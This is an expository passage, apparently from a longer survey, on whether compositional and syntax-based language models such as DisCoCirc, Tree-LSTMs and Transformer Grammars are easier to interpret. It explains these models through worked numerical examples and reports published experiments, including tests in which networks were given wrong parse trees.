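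Fyshe and colleagues also showed workers two lists of words for each of 200 phrases and asked which was closer to the phrase's meaning. Each list held the top words of the phrase's strongest dimension, one from NNSE and the other from CNNSE. Where a majority agreed, they preferred CNNSE 54.5% of the time and NNSE 29.5%, and found neither list related 11.5% of the time. This is direct evidence that people can get some meaning from a phrase's vector. However, CNNSE has two vectors for a phrase in its training data, one learned from the phrase's own contexts and one composed from its words, and the paper does not specify which kind the workers judged.

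The learned and composed vectors for a phrase can differ considerably. In the examples that Fyshe and colleagues published alongside the paper, the two vectors for "military aid" share three of their top five dimensions, including one about soldiers and one about advice and assistance. The composed vector also has a dimension about awards and honours, which comes from *aid* and has little to do with the phrase.

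Readable dimensions showed why the model failed on particular phrases. People rated "large number" and "great majority" as very similar, but the composed vectors shared none of their top ten dimensions. The strongest dimension for "great majority" was about candidates and caucuses, from the political sense of *majority*. One of the strongest for "large number" was about names and addresses, from numbers that identify people. The vectors mixed different senses of a word, a weakness also found in DepFunc's classes, and in both cases someone could find the problem by reading a few lists of words.

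The composed vector for "bad behavior" has a fault that is easier to miss. The learned vector for the phrase has a dimension for inconsistencies, faults and flaws, but the top five dimensions of the composed vector are those of *behavior*, in the same order, because that word's largest numbers outweigh those of *bad* in the average. Someone who read only those five would not learn that the behavior was bad.

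## Models that turn grammar into a circuit of functions

DepFunc and CNNSE give every word an ordinary vector and use the same arithmetic for every phrase, so *bad* can only add to the vector for *behavior* or multiply it. DisCoCat, the tensor model of Coecke and colleagues, instead treats verbs and adjectives as functions of the words they combine with. Its successor, DisCoCirc, handles whole texts. Researchers at Quantinuum have trained small DisCoCirc models and then examined their parts, which gives some direct evidence on whether structure helps people understand a trained model.

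### A verb as a table of numbers

In DisCoCat, a noun has the grammatical type *n* and a sentence has the type *s*. A transitive verb, which needs a noun on each side, has the type *nʳ s nˡ*. The types in "Federer beat Nadal" are

*n* (*nʳ s nˡ*) *n*

The first *n* cancels with *nʳ* and the last with *nˡ*. Only *s* remains, so the words form a sentence.

The cancellations also determine the arithmetic. The verb's tensor has one index for the subject, one for the sentence and one for the object. Wherever a noun cancels with part of the verb's type, the model multiplies the noun's numbers by the matching entries of the tensor and adds up the results:

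sentence*ⱼ* = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ₖ* subject*ᵢ* × verb*ᵢⱼₖ* × object*ₖ*

Suppose nouns have two dimensions, "grass courts" and "clay courts", with *Federer* at (3, 1) and *Nadal* at (1, 3). To keep the example small, let the sentence be a single number. The tensor for *beat* then has four entries, which are invented here:

| Subject's dimension | Object's dimension | Entry for *beat* | Federer beat Nadal | Nadal beat Federer |
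|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | Grass | 0 | 3 × 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 × 0 × 3 = 0 |
| Grass | Clay | 2 | 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Clay | Grass | 1 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 |
| Clay | Clay | 0 | 1 × 0 × 3 = 0 | 3 × 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Sum | | | 19 | 11 |

The two sentences get different results, and a reader can see that nearly all of the 19 comes from one entry.

Coecke and colleagues also give an example in which every number has an exact meaning. Each person has a separate dimension, and a sentence has the value 1 if true and 0 if false. The tensor for *likes* is a list of who likes whom. But these vectors no longer show which words are similar, and Coecke and colleagues call the idealisation far too simple for practical use.

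Realistic tensors are too large to read. Even with 300 dimensions throughout, instead of the 500 in Gamallo's example, the tensor for one transitive verb has 27 million entries. In *A Compositional Distributional Semantics, Two Concrete Constructions, and some Experimental Evaluations*, Sadrzadeh and Grefenstette (2011) showed how to build word and sentence spaces for such a model and tested them on text from the British National Corpus.

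*Foundations for Near-Term Quantum Natural Language Processing* (2020) proposes quantum computers as a natural fit for the model, partly because it is difficult to run on ordinary ones. Quantum systems combine by the same mathematics as the tensors, so a few qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, can represent a very large table. For example, describing the state of 25 qubits takes more than 33 million numbers. Using qubits may solve the storage problem, but it doesn't make the numbers easier to understand.

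### From sentences to texts

DisCoCat turns each sentence into a vector but cannot join sentences. DisCoCirc instead treats a text as a process that changes what the reader knows about the people and things in it. Each person or thing has a wire in a diagram, and each verb is a box that acts on the wires of the nouns it connects. In "Alice moved to the park. Alice grabbed the milk", one box acts on Alice's wire and the park's, and a later box acts on Alice's wire and the milk's. Words such as *to* and *not* are boxes with a hole that holds another word's box.

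To draw the circuit, a program has to parse each sentence and work out which words refer to the same person. If the second sentence began with "She", misidentifying that person would attach the milk to the wrong wire. According to *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026), which covers circuits for English and Urdu, researchers have suggested that text circuits are partly independent of language, because they leave out grammatical details and choices of style.

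How the model grows depends on whether its boxes are quantum operations or small neural networks. In the neural version, the sizes of side-by-side wires add, so two nouns with 36 numbers each make a list of 72, and a box that linearly transforms this list into another of the same length needs 72 × 72, or 5,184, numbers. In the quantum version, the sizes multiply, so each extra qubit doubles the length of the list that describes the quantum state.

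### Explanations from the diagram

Tull and colleagues treat an interpretation as a set of human terms attached to the parts of a diagram. They describe three ways to explain an output from such a circuit, each of which requires the trained parts to meet a different condition.

The simplest use of such a circuit is to show that an input cannot affect an output. In "Alice hired Bob and then spoke to Claire", the box for *hired* joins Alice's wire to Bob's, and the box for *spoke to* then joins Alice's wire to Claire's. No path leads from Claire to Bob's final state, so nothing about Claire can change the answer to a question about Bob alone.

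For this argument to work, discarding everything that comes out of a box must have the same effect as discarding everything that goes in. A reader can then delete any box whose outputs go unused. Ordinary functions and the standard operations of a quantum computer meet this condition whatever parameter values they learn in training, but some operations in DisCoCat do not. A transformer that predicts the next word gives a limited form of this guarantee, since later words cannot change the vectors of earlier ones, but any earlier word may affect any later one.

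Tull and colleagues note that the guarantee suits texts that list facts in order but may not suit others. For example, if a text reads "Alice hired Bob. Alice had no authority to hire anyone", the second sentence should cast doubt on Bob's job. But its box acts only on Alice's wire and comes after the box for "hired", so it cannot change Bob's wire.

Researchers can also explain an answer by replacing part of the diagram. Suppose the model answers yes to "Is Bob employed?" after the sentence about Alice, Bob and Claire. To check that the answer comes from the hiring, a researcher can remove the box for *hired*, or replace it with the box for *fired*, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model reached its answer in some other way. Researchers can test a black box similarly by changing a word in its input, but here they already know that Claire is irrelevant and can work with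 a smaller diagram. Replacing a box is informative only if the new box means what its label suggests. If training left *fired* with much the same function as *hired*, an unchanged answer might reflect a fault in *fired*.

The most ambitious kind is a proof by rewriting, in which the reader replaces pieces of the diagram with equal pieces until only the answer is left. Tull and colleagues use the text "Bob is in the kitchen. Claire is in the garden. Alice follows Bob", with the question "Where is Alice?" The proof uses two rules:

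1. If one person follows another, both are in the same place.
2. If someone is in a place, the answer to "Where is this person?" is that place.

The first rule turns "Alice follows Bob" into "Alice is in the kitchen", and the second turns that sentence and the question into "the kitchen". The proof also covers the same story with any other names and places, if the rules hold for them.

These rules are equations between the functions in the boxes, and a trained model may not satisfy them. A designer can build them in, reward the model for satisfying them during training, or check for them afterwards. They will often hold only approximately. If each replacement is off by at most 0.05 and later steps do not magnify the error, a proof with ten replacements could be off by as much as 0.5. Tull and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet shown that such proofs work for rich trained models.

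### Plotting words on a sphere

Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024) checked rules of this kind in *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing*, the first study to train DisCoCirc models on texts and inspect their internals. They generated stories about people walking in different directions, such as "Bob walks west. Alice walks north. Alice turns right. Bob follows Alice." The model's task was to determine whether two of the people were going the same way. One set of stories used only north and south, and the other used all four directions.

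Duneau and colleagues trained the model on stories with up to eight people. Its accuracy did not fall on larger stories, including some with up to 30 people that they ran on a quantum computer with 20 trapped-ion qubits. A small transformer and an older type of network, trained on the same stories, did no better than guessing on the larger ones. Neither did GPT-4, which dates from 2023 and is a poor guide to current models. The researchers warn that the comparison with these networks has limits. They helped their own model by fixing some of the meanings by hand. For example, they defined "turns right" as the exact reverse of "turns left", and "goes in the opposite direction of" as "follows" plus "turns around".

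Each person had one qubit, whose state corresponds to a point on or inside a sphere, so the researchers could plot the operation the model had learned for each word. In the north-south model, the two directions lay near opposite poles, and "turns around" was a rotation about 6 degrees off a half turn. These errors add up, and after 30 turns, which should cancel out, the person faces the wrong way. "Follows" moves both people's states back towards the poles, which removes the error. The plots let a reader predict that the model will start to fail if someone turns around more than about 15 times without a "follows" in between.

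The plots for the four-direction model showed a more serious problem. North was close to west, and south was close to east, so the model distinguished only two directions. It still scored well because few stories ended with the two people's directions at right angles.

Duneau and colleagues tested this account by adding a sentence to the end of each story. Adding "turns left" or "turns right", which put more pairs at right angles, lowered accuracy. Adding "turns around" made little difference, and adding "follows" raised accuracy to 100%. These results fit the plots, although the accuracy scores alone had suggested that the model understood four directions.

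This method depends on the model being tiny. Describing n qubits takes 4ⁿ − 1 numbers, which is three for one qubit, 15 for two and more than a million for ten. Even for two qubits, the researchers had to draw coloured surfaces inside a pair of spheres. Qubits can also become entangled, in which case describing each one separately doesn't capture their joint state. Modelling four directions correctly would take two qubits per person, so once the error was fixed, each person's state would no longer fit on a single sphere.

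### A reading test with 39 words

In *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, Duneau (2025) tried a way of inspecting models that does not require pictures of each word. The task came from bAbI, a collection of artificial reading tests. A typical story is "Clara went to the bathroom. Bill travelled to the kitchen. Bill picked up the football. Clara moved back to the office", and the question is "Is Bill in the kitchen?" The answer is always yes or no, and the objects don't affect it. The vocabulary has 39 words, not counting articles, including eight people, eight places and four objects.

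The model answers a question by turning it into two statements, such as "Bill is in the kitchen" and "Bill is not in the kitchen". It builds a circuit for each and chooses the statement whose circuit overlaps more with the story's circuit. The quantum version again used one qubit per noun, though this time ordinary computers simulated it. The final neural models used between 2 and 36 numbers per noun, with boxes that were either linear or could also compute nonlinear functions. Duneau built the diagrams by hand from a parser's output.

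Both versions faced several tests of whether they had learned general rules. Duneau scored three of these by combining a model's accuracy on the training stories with any drop in accuracy on the test stories:

score = (1 − 2 × drop) × training accuracy

A model with 95% training accuracy and 75% test accuracy therefore scores (1 − 0.4) × 0.95 = 0.57. The score is not an accuracy, so a value near 0.5 does not mean the model was guessing.

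| Test | What changes in the test stories | Quantum version | Neural version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | They have more sentences | About 0.52 | About 0.52 |
| Substitutivity | They use more synonyms | About 0.65 | About 0.65 |
| Systematicity | They pair people and places in new ways | Above 0.6 | At most 0.5 |

On the first two tests, accuracy was 90% to 97% in training and 70% to 80% on the test stories. On new pairings, the nonlinear neural version did no better than guessing. This is surprising because the model's circuit treats every person in the same way, and it shows that a compositional structure does not guarantee that the parts will work in new combinations.

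In the last test, Duneau gave some of the training stories wrong answers and checked whether the models learned the errors or followed a general rule instead. The quantum model mostly followed the rule with up to 30% of the answers wrong. The neural model showed no clear pattern and lost accuracy on new stories even when all its training answers were right, so it had probably memorised many of them. Someone trying to interpret a model that has memorised its stories may not find a rule in it.

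The comparison does not settle which version is better in general. The neural models needed much more tuning, and Duneau did not have the resources to tune all of them fully. When Duneau repeated the productivity test with different splits of the data, the scores were somewhat lower, and the basic quantum model's scores varied the most. The study did not include a transformer, so it can't show how either version compares with one.

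### What the model had learned

To find out why the quantum model from the productivity test did worse on longer stories, Duneau then compared short pieces of circuit, such as those for "Andrew moves to the park" and "Clara moves to the park". The comparison measured how much their results overlap, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same). Before most comparisons, Duneau attached one of the two possible answers to each piece so that only differences relevant to the question would count.

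The representations of individual words mostly seemed to make sense. The people had starting states similar to each other, as did the places. The movement verbs formed two groups, although they all mean the same thing in this task. Verbs such as *grabbed* and *took* behaved alike once Duneau attached the question, but verbs for putting things down varied more.

The model also handled the simplest cases correctly. It recognised that Andrew is in the park after moving there, and that he is not there if nothing has happened, a situation that never occurs in the training stories. The problems appeared in longer pieces:

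| Pieces compared | Overlap if the model worked correctly | Overlap found |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew goes to the park; Andrew goes to the kitchen | Low | Close to 0 |
| Andrew goes to the park; Clara goes to the park | Low | 0 with "Andrew is not in the park" attached, but large with "Andrew is in the park" |
| Andrew goes to the park, then the kitchen; he goes to the kitchen, then the park | Low | Fairly high |
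| Andrew goes to the kitchen, then the park; he goes only to the park | High | About 0.5 |
| Andrew enters the park before Clara; Clara enters before Andrew | High | Low |
| Andrew and then Clara enter the park; only Andrew enters | High | About 0.5 |
| Andrew picks up an object, then goes to the park; he only goes to the park | High | High |

The model was good at telling places apart and ignoring objects that people picked up, but bad at telling who had entered a place and when. Duneau concluded that it had learned to answer something like "Is somebody in the park?" instead of "Is Andrew in the park?"

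The overlaps alone do not prove this. The model's answer depends on the difference between its scores for the two statements, so a large overlap under one of them need not lead to a wrong answer, and Duneau did not check every comparison needed for proof. Sorting the test stories by how many of their sentences mentioned the place in the question gave stronger support. When someone else was in that place, the model tended to be wrong, usually by answering yes. Longer stories contain more such sentences, which explains the drop in accuracy. In a short story, the only person in the park is more likely to be Andrew, so the simpler question often has the same answer.

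The circuit diagram helps explain how the mistake was possible. Andrew and Clara have separate wires, but if both go to the park, both of their wires pass through a box with the park's wire, and the question uses the park's wire as well as Andrew's. Clara can therefore affect the answer, although the labels alone might suggest that the model keeps her and Andrew apart. According to the diagram, she could not affect it if she went only to the kitchen and Andrew never did. The diagram shows where interference could occur, but only an experiment revealed that it did.

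Duneau also gives a likely reason why the model fails to forget people's earlier locations. Most of its quantum operations are reversible, and a reversible operation cannot erase information. Duneau suggests that future work try adding qubits that the model could discard, which would give it a way to forget.

Someone could have discovered the confusion between Andrew and Clara without examining the model's internals, by testing stories in which another person enters the park. The same method works on any transformer. The model's structure made it possible to test pieces that are not complete stories and to connect the error to particular parts. But Duneau had to choose which pieces to compare. With eight people and eight places, there are 64 ways for one person to make one move and 4,096 sequences of two moves, before counting different verbs. Duneau tested a sample based on rules that a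 correct model should follow, so a mistake that broke none of those rules could have gone unnoticed.

### Inspecting larger circuits

Comparing pieces is more likely to work on large models than plotting words is, and Duneau expects it could also work for neural circuits. Simulating the quantum circuit for a whole text soon becomes impractical. A simple simulation of the walking stories needs 2²⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ numbers for *n* people, which is about 4.6 billion billion for 30 people. More efficient methods exist, but Duneau and colleagues found that their computing requirements also grow exponentially. *Quantum Algorithms for Compositional Text Processing* (2024) proves that question answering in this model is at least as hard as any problem that quantum computers can solve efficiently. This result applies to the model rather than to reading in general, since another program might answer the same questions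 easily.

This is a problem for transparency as well as for speed. Someone can record every intermediate value of a calculation on an ordinary computer, but measuring a qubit generally disturbs it, so an observer cannot watch a quantum calculation without changing it. Tull and colleagues suggest training small measuring devices that report familiar properties, such as colour or brightness, from a chosen wire. These would be extra trained parts, and someone would have to check what they measured.

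More recent theory concerns how to match a complicated model to a simpler description that people can follow. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) require that translating the detailed model's result into the simpler terms give the same answer as translating the input first and then running the simpler model. They also define a stricter version, in which each part of the simpler model corresponds to a particular arrangement of parts in the detailed one, and take first steps towards applying the idea to quantum circuits.

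For Duneau's model, the simpler description might be a program that marks a place as occupied whenever anyone enters it. The basic condition would require the program to give the same answers as the model on every story, including the wrong answers about Andrew. Under the stricter condition, the box for "moves to" would also have to mark the place as occupied. Duneau's division of the test stories gives only a rough check of the basic condition, because the answer to "Is somebody in the park?" predicts the model's mistakes imperfectly.

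## Neural networks that follow a tree, and whether the tree matters

DisCoCirc learns a separate function for each word, whereas a recursive neural network, an older and simpler design, learns one function and applies it wherever words join in the syntax tree. People can read the tree, but the function is a large table of numbers learned in training. Researchers have tested how much the tree contributes by giving such networks the wrong trees, and accuracy hardly changed on many tasks.

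### One learned function for every phrase

Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, used recursive networks to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. On a dependency tree, the simplest version computes a vector *hⱼ* for each word *j* together with everything below it:

*hⱼ* = tanh(*Wxⱼ* + *U* Σ*ₖ hₖ* + *b*)

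Here *xⱼ* is the word's static vector, and the sum runs over its dependents. Training determines the tables *W* and *U* and the list *b*. The function tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1.

Suppose each vector is a single number, with *Federer* at 0.8, *Nadal* at −0.3 and *beat* at 0.2, and that *W* is 1, *U* is 0.5 and *b* is 0. The two names have no dependents, so they become tanh(0.8) = 0.66 and tanh(−0.3) = −0.29. Their sum is 0.37, and the sentence becomes tanh(0.2 + 0.5 × 0.37), which is also about 0.37. "Nadal beat Federer" gives the same result, because the formula adds up the dependents and does not use their labels.

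Tai, Socher and Manning (2015), in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, introduced a more elaborate version, the Tree-LSTM. An LSTM is a network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running memory. In a Tree-LSTM, each word in the tree has its own memory:

*cⱼ* = *iⱼ* ⊙ *uⱼ* + Σ*ₖ fⱼₖ* ⊙ *cₖ*

The vector *uⱼ* is the result of the simple formula above. The vectors *iⱼ* and *fⱼₖ* are gates, with values between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the head word and its dependents. The model keeps the parts of dependent *k*'s memory where *fⱼₖ* is near 1 and drops the parts where it is near 0. Another gate controls how much of the memory goes into *hⱼ*.

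A gate records how much of *Nadal* the model kept, but it is hard for a person to read. In one of the models that Tai and colleagues trained, each gate has 150 numbers, one for each unnamed dimension, and the composition function has 203,400 learned numbers. Tai and colleagues suggest that the gates could learn to favour important words, but their examples show which sentences end up with similar vectors rather than what the gates do.

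The dependency version still ignores the dependency labels. Tai and colleagues motivate tree models with "cats climb trees" and "trees climb cats", which pose the same problem as the Federer sentences. According to their formulas, the dependency Tree-LSTM can't distinguish the two if the parser makes *climb* the root of both. Anyone who trusted the trees would think it could. This is the fault that Gauderis and colleagues warn about, and it occurs here in a real and successful model.

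The dependency Tree-LSTM did well even though it didn't distinguish between grammatical relations, because this flaw hardly affected scores on the test. On a set of sentence pairs that people had rated for relatedness, its scores correlated with the ratings at 0.87, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary LSTM. Of two earlier recursive networks, one used a separate table of weights for each grammatical relation and the other didn't, but both reached 0.79.

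Tai and colleagues also built a version for constituency trees, which group words into nested phrases, as in [Federer [beat Nadal]]. This version has separate tables for the left and right parts of a phrase, so it can represent the two Federer sentences differently. It did best at sorting film reviews into five grades of sentiment, where its accuracy was 51.0%, compared with 49.1% for the best ordinary LSTM.

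The sentiment models help a reader by predicting the sentiment of every phrase. Tai and colleagues could train a classifier that works at every node of the tree because Socher and colleagues' data include a sentiment label for each phrase. If the model wrongly classifies a review as negative, a person can look for the phrase where the prediction became negative. The tree alone doesn't provide this information, but the classifier shows only one property of each phrase's vector, and training it required people to label the phrases.

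### Writing the tree together with the words

Tree-LSTMs need a finished tree before they start. *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2016) introduced a network that produces a sentence and its constituency tree together. At each step, the network opens a phrase, adds a word or closes the current phrase. When it closes a phrase, a composition function combines the parts into a single vector that then represents the whole phrase.

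The published model had a bug in its composition function, and Dyer and colleagues later issued a correction with better results. The bug wasn't visible in the trees because a tree shows only when composition happens and which parts are combined, so a faulty function can still produce sensible-looking trees.

Kuncoro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016), in *What Do Recurrent Neural Network Grammars Learn About Syntax?*, asked what the composition function does, and first tested whether it matters. The network stores its progress in a stack of composed phrases, a list of the words so far and a list of past steps. Only the stack uses composition. Removing the stack raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 105.2 to 113.1, about the same as the 113.4 of an LSTM with no grammar. Removing either list made little difference. *Finding Syntax in Human Encephalography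 with Beam Search* (2018) reports that a network with composition also accounted for an early response in people's brain activity better than one without it.

Kuncoro and colleagues found the original function hard to interpret, so they replaced it with one designed to be easier to read. The new function gives each part of a phrase a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and adds up the parts' vectors in those proportions. These are some of the weights it learned:

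| Phrase | Weights |
|---|---|
| the final hour | *the* 0.00, *final* 0.18, *hour* 0.81 |
| at + noun phrase | *at* 0.99, noun phrase 0.01 |
| handle + noun phrase | *handle* 0.09, noun phrase 0.91 |
| did n't + verb phrase | *did* 0.39, *n't* 0.60, verb phrase 0.01 |

Linguists hold that most phrases have a head, the word that determines what kind of phrase it is. The model's weights largely match this view for noun phrases, where the last noun gets most of the weight. For verb phrases, standard rules make the verb the head, but in simple cases the model puts most of the weight on the noun phrase. If it weighted "beat Nadal" the way it weights "handle" plus a noun phrase, its representation of the phrase would come mostly from *Nadal*.

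To measure the agreement, Kuncoro and colleagues treated the highest-weighted part of each phrase as its head and converted the result into dependency trees. Only 49.8% of words had the same head as under one standard set of rules, and 40.4% under another. When the dependent was a verb, about 90% of the links differed. So even with the correct tree, a linguist who assumed that the network's phrases were built around their usual heads would often be wrong.

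These weights are the most direct reading anyone has taken from this kind of network, but they leave a lot out. A weight of 0.91 shows how heavily the noun phrase's vector counts in the sum, but not what the vector contains. The weights also don't capture the next step, in which a gate mixes the sum with a learned vector for the type of phrase. And they come from the replacement function, which performed about as well as the original but may not have worked the same way.

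Transformer Grammars apply the same idea to transformers. Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Grammars*, write the tree into the text as labelled brackets:

(S (NP the blue bird NP) (VP sings VP) S)

S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase and VP for verb phrase. The model predicts brackets and words one at a time, and the brackets determine what it can attend to. At "NP)", it can attend only to the parts of the noun phrase, which it combines into one vector. (In practice each closing bracket appears twice, once to compose the phrase and once to predict what comes next.) After composing the phrase, the model can no longer attend to its individual words, so at *sings* it can use the vector for "the blue bird" but not the vector for *blue*.

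This gives a reader the kind of guarantee that DisCoCirc's diagrams provide, because any effect *blue* has on later words must pass through the vector for its phrase. The guarantee is weaker for information entering a phrase's vector from outside the phrase. By the transformer's second layer, the vector for *sings* already contains information about the bird, which can then enter the vector for the verb phrase. Sartran and colleagues argue that training discourages this, because later words have a more direct way to get the same information.

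They also trained probes, small models that try to recover a given property from a vector, on the vectors for whole phrases. The probes easily recovered a phrase's immediate parts from the vector that combined them, but had more trouble recovering its words than they did with an ordinary transformer's vectors. The combined vector therefore seems to preserve a phrase's grammar better than its wording, but nobody can yet explain how the composition function produces that vector.

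### Replacing the tree with a wrong one

If a network does well because it follows the grammar, it should do worse with a tree that has nothing to do with the grammar. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018) tested this with Tree-LSTMs on ten tasks in *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*. One set of networks used constituency trees from a parser. Others used trees that anyone could draw without knowing the language. A balanced tree splits the sentence in half, then keeps halving the parts until it reaches single words. A right-branching tree joins the last two words, then adds the preceding words one at a time.

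The table gives results for five of the tasks. The first three rows are percentages of correct answers, and the last two are scores for how closely the output matches a reference text.

| Task | Parsed | Balanced | Right-branching | LSTM, no tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news item | 92.0 | 92.1 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| Relation between two nouns | 68.6 | 69.6 | 68.7 | 67.4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 82.8 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
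| Translation into Chinese | 22.2 | 22.3 | 23.1 | 21.3 |
| Reproducing the sentence | 72.9 | 76.0 | 80.4 | 67.0 |

Networks often did better with a tree, but using the correct tree gave no further benefit. Shi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the distance that information has to travel. In a balanced tree over 32 words, every word is five steps from the top. In a right-branching tree, the first word is one step away and the last is 31. The right-branching tree suits a program that writes a sentence from left to right, since a mistake at the start spoils everything after it. To test the effect of distance, they generated random trees of varying depth for three tasks and found that the network generally did better with shallower trees.

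The set-up favours the wrong trees in one way, because the networks in the table use an LSTM to read the sentence in both directions before they use the tree, so each word's vector already contains information about its neighbours. When Shi and colleagues ran the networks without this step, the parsed trees beat the balanced ones on seven of the ten tasks, but never by more than 0.4 points, and they still did clearly worse at reproducing the sentence.

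Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, ran a similar test on whether one sentence follows from another, and included random trees. With the extra reading step, the network was right 68.2% of the time with parsed trees, 68.2% with balanced trees and 68.0% with random trees. Without that step, the figures were 67.6%, 66.5% and 66.2%. Each figure is the best of five runs, so the larger gap without the reading step is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a network needs the correct tree less if its words already carry some context.

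They mainly studied networks that build their own trees. Such a network is trained only on the task, without examples of correct trees, and learns whatever way of grouping the words gives the best answers. The stronger of the two designs they tested reached 69.5%, better than any network with parsed trees. Yet its trees shared only 19% of their phrases with human-drawn ones, less than the 21% for random trees. Trees from two runs of this design shared about half of their phrases. The other design almost always joined the words strictly from left to right, which makes it much like an ordinary LSTM.

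The stronger design did follow some patterns, joining the first two words of a sentence 77% of the time and usually attaching words such as *not* to whatever came next. For a sentence beginning "We briefly discussed", it produced the phrase "we briefly". Williams and colleagues note that, taken at face value, this tree would mean the sentence was about "those of us who are brief".

The tree faithfully records the order in which the network combined the words, and it is easy to read. It still misleads people, because they assume that the phrases in a tree are units of meaning. This makes it an odd case for the definitions of transparency.

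If a type of network does equally well with correct and random trees, its success on that task doesn't come from following the grammar, so it's wrong to claim that it works because it composes meanings as linguists describe. But both studies trained a new network for each kind of tree, so a network trained on parsed trees may still depend on them heavily and might fail badly if given random trees afterwards. The tree can therefore still help explain a particular answer. Testing this requires changing the tree given to a trained network and running it again, as in the check on the "object" label.

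The same control would be easy to run on DepFunc by rebuilding its stored vectors with the relation labels shuffled and scoring it again on the 199 English pairs. If the correlation stayed near 53, selectional preferences would not account for DepFunc's score, contrary to Gamallo's explanation.

### Tasks where the correct tree helps

The tasks Shi and colleagues used may not need much grammar. For example, the topic of a news item is usually clear from a few words. Shi and colleagues did not conclude that parse trees are useless. Sartran and colleagues used tests designed to require grammar, in which a model passes if it assigns certain words a higher or lower probability, in line with what a human reader would expect.

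Their Transformer Grammars scored 82.5 on these tests, and the same transformer without trees scored 69.5. They then retrained the model on wrong trees. Left-branching trees gave 57.2, right-branching trees 52.1, and trees with the order of the parts reversed 53.9. The wrong trees did worse than the correct ones, the opposite of what Shi and colleagues found, and also worse than no trees. Part of the drop may come from the labels. The left-branching version of the example sentence misleadingly marks "the blue" as a verb phrase, whereas Shi and colleagues' trees had no labels.

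The strict rule about attention also worsened predictions on whole documents, where Transformer Grammars had a perplexity of 26.3, against 23.1 for the transformer without trees. They were especially poor at predicting words that had already appeared in an earlier sentence, because the model had compressed each earlier sentence into a single vector. A transformer that read the same brackets with no restriction on its attention had a perplexity of 22.1 and scored 80.2 on grammar.

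Later work has mostly relaxed the rule. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) compared more than ten designs and found that they beat a plain transformer on grammar tests and at summarising. It also found that models did better if they could still use the individual words inside a finished phrase when predicting later words. That access removes the guarantee about *blue*, which makes the models harder to reason about.

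Other designs use the tree more lightly. *Pushdown Layers* (2023) adds a record of how deeply each word is nested, which influences attention without determining it. *Tree-Planted Transformers* (2024) shapes the attention weights to match trees during training, after which the model runs as an ordinary transformer and outputs no tree. Such a model may capture more grammar than a plain transformer without making that grammar any more visible to users. *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization* (Nandi, Manning and Murty, 2025) also builds a preference for trees into training, and *GiLT* (2026) uses dependency graphs.

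*Does Traversal Order Matter?* (2026) studies the order in which a model writes out the tree. A model does best on grammar tests when it finishes each phrase before starting the next, but it then has to choose words before it has predicted the overall structure. If it writes the top of the tree first, it must predict the structure before it has any words.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison so far, in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*. They trained models with up to a billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), a much larger scale than earlier work of this kind, though still small beside a current chatbot. Their most useful control is a model that reads meaningless dummy tokens between the words. Brackets make a text longer, which gives a transformer more computation steps, and dummy tokens do the same without adding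 any grammar.

| What the model reads | Average of 11 tasks | Minimal pairs | Grammar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 53.2 | 79.7 | 88.0 |
| Words and brackets | 53.6 | 81.8 | 90.0 |
| Words and brackets, closing brackets doubled | 55.9 | 81.0 | 89.0 |
| Words and two dummy tokens after each | 55.8 | 80.4 | 86.6 |

The 11 tasks mostly test knowledge and common sense. Each minimal pair consists of two nearly identical sentences, one of them ungrammatical. The grammar tests are the kind that Sartran and colleagues used. On the 11 tasks, dummy tokens did as well as the best trees, so the improvement over words alone is weak evidence that grammar helps. The trees kept a small lead on the tests of grammar. In smaller models trained on less than a billion words of BBC news, brackets had raised the score on minimal pairs by about ten points. Wang and colleagues changed the model's size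 and the amount and kind of training text, so it isn't clear which change let the plain transformer catch up.

Shuffling the brackets in one of the small models lowered its score on minimal pairs from 81.0 to 67.8, below the 70.8 for words alone, but its accuracy on yes-or-no questions stayed at 68.1%. The two lines of evidence therefore agree better than they first seem to. The correct tree matters for judging grammar but matters little for many other uses of a language model.

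None of this shows that a person can understand how the better models work. The billion-parameter models use standard attention, so every word can draw on every earlier word and bracket. A person can read the brackets, but the model may make little use of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may summarise a phrase at its closing bracket, but they did not test this.

### The parser as part of the model

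The trees usually come from a parser, unless the network builds its own, and any explanation that starts from a parser's tree inherits the parser's mistakes. Williams and colleagues use the standard example "I saw the man with the telescope". The man has the telescope if "with the telescope" attaches to *man*, but the speaker used it to look at him if the phrase attaches to *saw*.

Suppose a model averages the vectors of the two parts it combines at each step, and each vector has one dimension for people and one for instruments. Leaving out *I*, let *saw* be (2, 2), "the man" (8, 0) and "with the telescope" (0, 8).

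| Attachment | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| To *man* | man + telescope = (4, 4) | with *saw* = (3, 3) |
| To *saw* | saw + man = (5, 1) | with telescope = (2.5, 4.5) |

The words and the rule are the same, but the telescope's share of the result goes from a quarter to a half. If the parser picks the wrong attachment, every later step is still correct, so checking the arithmetic won't reveal the error. A person would have to spot it in the tree, which takes some knowledge of grammar and of what the writer meant.

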